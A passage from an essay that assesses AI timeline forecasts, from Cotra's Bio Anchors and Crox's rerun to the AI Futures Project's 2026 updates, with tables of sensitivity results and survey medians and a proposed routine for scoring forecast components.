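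The 2030 figure is roughly the average of three scenarios Crox built, with full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, and did not come directly from these runs. He worked out the scenarios in spreadsheets because the interactive model did not allow fine adjustments. The spreadsheets leave out the feedback from AI to research and the economy until about a year before full automation, at which point Crox added a speedup by hand. In the middle scenario, he also assumed that growth in compute would slow from 4 times a year to 2.5 times by the early 2030s as training runs became too expensive.

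The scenarios leave out most of what Davidson had added to Bio Anchors. Crox argued that this matters little, because AI contributes little to research until the last year, and that the middle scenario would reach full automation by about 2030 even without the feedback. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes this argument harder to accept. However, the fastest scenario has AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which will not happen.

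### Why sensitivity analysis missed the problem

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a forecast changes when its inputs change. In the simplest kind, the forecaster varies one input across its plausible range, holds the others fixed and records how the forecast date changes.

Alexander describes the gap Bio Anchors had to cover as twelve orders of magnitude. The table uses that figure and holds growth constant to show what such a test might have found in 2020.

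| Inputs | Wait in years |
|---|---|
| Effective compute grows 3.6 times a year | 21.6 |
| Same, with a threshold 100 times lower | 18.0 |
| Same, with algorithms improving 1.9 times a year instead of 1.3 | 16.6 |
| Same, with algorithms improving 3 times a year instead of 1.3 | 13.1 |

Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3 to 3 brings the date forward by more than eight years. The threshold would have to be more than 50,000 times lower to have the same effect.

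Cotra discussed which parameters mattered most, and readers could change them with an online tool. But Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those typically forecast today. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wrote two years later that the model was overconfident because it used single values for some core inputs instead of distributions.

Alexander thinks a formal analysis with distributions could have identified algorithmic progress as decisive. That is probably right, but the analysis would not have fixed the forecast. The fastest rate in the evidence Cotra cited was a halving every 13 months, or 1.9 times a year. As the table shows, testing that rate would have moved the date by five years, which is enough to justify more research on algorithms, but the range would still have excluded a rate of 3 times a year. A sensitivity analysis that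 identifies which input deserves attention still cannot show that the range for that input is too narrow.

Changing one input at a time also misses errors that run in the same direction, as Cotra's did. A better method gives every input a distribution, runs the model thousands of times and calculates:

**input's share of the variance = variance of the average date at each value of the input / total variance of the date**

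An input's share of the variance is the fraction that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the input's true value. If the inputs are independent and their shares add up to less than 1, the remainder comes from interactions between them, such as a threshold that matters more when growth is slow.

### Whether dividing the question helped

Because Cotra published her inputs separately, Alexander and Crox could keep the ones that had held up and replace the others. They could not have done this with a forecast that gave only the date 2052. Having separate inputs also let a reader spot the weak one early. Alexander recalls that the blogger nostalgebraist, in a critique mainly about hardware trends, remarked that Cotra's forecast for algorithms rested on very little research.

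A model with many inputs gives a critic many things to correct. Someone who already believes that 2052 is too late will look for inputs that are too slow, and may stop looking once the date seems right. Alexander's evidence that the repaired model works is that its date of 2030 matches current opinion, but this compares the forecast with other forecasts, not with an event.

The same record also supports Alexander's harsher conclusion that one badly estimated parameter can ruin a project that gets almost everything else right. Multiplying components protects against this only if the errors happen to cancel, and in this case they added up.

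Whether Cotra was right about the threshold or lucky is harder to judge. Alexander argues that her horizon lengths of seconds, hours and years all now look wrong by at least a factor of ten, because AI already does most tasks that take people seconds and probably does not need to manage projects lasting years. He says the errors cancel, and that a model with only the most plausible anchor would give almost the same date. But that anchor is itself a guess, and two wrong guesses on either side of it are weak evidence for the method that produced them.

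Alexander's defense of the threshold also conflicts with Crox's rerun. If the old threshold was about right, correcting the growth rates puts full automation in the mid-2030s. If it arrives before 2030, the old threshold was probably thousands of times too high, or AI sped up its own development much more than Davidson expected. Nobody will know which is true until AI reaches full automation.

As far as anyone can tell, Yudkowsky did better on the date than Cotra without estimating any of the components. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so the date should be earlier than Cotra's whether or not deep learning was enough. Alexander thinks deep learning has turned out to be enough and that no new paradigm has appeared. Others count the models introduced in 2024, which spend longer reasoning before they answer, as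 the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Either way, Cotra's formula left out the route to AI he described, and better inputs would not have added it.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project's revisions to its forecasts show how one component can push a date in both directions. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved full automation of coding later, largely by lowering the expected speedup from AI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

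The project had been using METR's time horizons to set the threshold for the automated coder. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives: AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo's overall median was now November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

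The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

**months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (current uplift − 1))**

Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20, which give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. But estimates of current uplift varied widely. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the wait is 33 months for an uplift of 1.2 and 13 months for an uplift of 4, so uncertainty about current uplift alone moves the date by 20 months.

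In November 2026, METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was making progress changed the forecast again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

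All the forecasters who worked on the update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They cite METR's report as the biggest influence. The change was driven by the component for how much AI speeds up research, which is the same one they had lowered in December 2025.

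Lifland and colleagues updated their model by keeping only the simulations in which the speedup reached 1.7 by November, which gave a median of February 2027. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but when the evidence is this unexpected, few simulations remain and the forecast depends on what else is true in them. Most of the remaining simulations also had AI that was already unusually good at choosing research directions. If the real speedup has another cause, those are the wrong simulations to keep. The forecast moved later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May. Several simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also looked for the reason their model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusion.

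Other people doubt that METR's evidence justifies such a large change. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress mostly doubt a separate component, which is that an AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else. They argue, for example, that AI will lack data from other fields. Tadepalli also thinks more compute for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration.

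A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread active since 2024, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to help from AI agents. Anthropic's models went through a similar change in late 2025, which may be the same gain from new training methods, arriving later. If so, progress would continue at the new rate, whereas feedback from AI research should make it accelerate further. Another year of data should help distinguish the two explanations.

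Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz suspects that many people are making changes they should have made months before. If so, part of the jump comes from forecasters responding late to earlier evidence rather than from what METR discovered.

### Direct forecasts over the same years

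Direct forecasts have also changed a lot. Sarma and colleagues report the median dates from surveys of AI researchers and from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts.

| Made in | Modular forecast | Direct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2052 (Bio Anchors) | About 2070 (Metaculus) |
| 2022 | 2040 (Cotra's revised view) | 2060 (researchers) |
| 2023 | 2043 (Davidson) | 2047 (researchers) |
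| 2025–26 | About 2030 (Crox) | About 2033 (Metaculus) |

The modular forecast is earlier than the direct forecast in every row. If advanced AI arrives around 2030, Bio Anchors will have been too late by about 22 years and the Metaculus users of 2020 by about 40. The error in Bio Anchors should therefore be compared with the larger errors in direct forecasts from the same period.

The accuracy of these forecasts can't be compared fairly, because none has come due and they define the target differently. Metaculus uses a less demanding definition of AGI than many others, while the researchers were asked about machines that outperform people at every task. Definitions can matter more than methods. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines that could do the work.

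Cotra also spent far longer on the question than most survey respondents, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of dividing the question from the effect of the extra time. The direct forecasters may have read Bio Anchors. Yudkowsky, who did not use a modular forecast, expected AI sooner than Cotra did, so choosing him as the direct forecaster would reverse the result.

Forecasts over shorter periods are easier to score. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast from March 2025 shows that a forecast can identify the right components and still be inaccurate. Todd correctly predicted that four sources of progress, including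 larger training runs and AI agents, would keep working, but gave numbers for them that were too low.

A fair test would give both methods equal time and research, and would forecast something whose outcome can be known within a few years. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate on, and that independent researchers have not systematically replicated either Cotra's model or Davidson's.

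### Scoring components fairly

Scores for separate components are more useful than an overall grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. The answer depended on the weighting. Averages across categories gave 58–66%, while the average and median across individual predictions were 75% and 84%. The overall figure also did not show the most important component, the uplift from AI, which in the same grading was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Yet by November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

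Measurements can also be too imprecise to score a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already considered the prediction much too conservative. But the 95% interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than Cotra's range.

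A panel could forecast a benchmark perfectly and still give the next panel a badly misleading input. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from benchmark scores, with figures from real work inside AI companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or almost three years at one doubling every seven months.

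The following routine would avoid most of the problems in this record:

1. On the day of the forecast, save each panel's full range, its definitions, the data source that will settle its question, and a working copy of the model. Save a direct forecast of the same target too.
2. Once a year, record where each outcome fell in the panel's range and how uncertain the measurement is. If the measurement is wider than the panel's range, wait for a better one.
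3. Convert each error into years on the final date by changing only that input. Then compare the panel with a rule that simply extended the previous trend.
4. When replacing several components, run the model with each change alone and with all of them together. Publish every result, since the separate shifts will rarely add up.
5. If an outcome falls outside a panel's 90% range, look for a missing cause or a faulty equation before changing the number. Ask the other panels whether the surprise affects their components.
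6. Keep the threshold separate from the components that events can settle. A larger training run that does not reach the target rules out some low values, but agreement between the new total and current opinion confirms nothing. Label any other change to the threshold as a judgment.
7. Leave the old version running beside the new one. If the replacement was a mistake, or an overreaction to one report, the old version may turn out to be closer.
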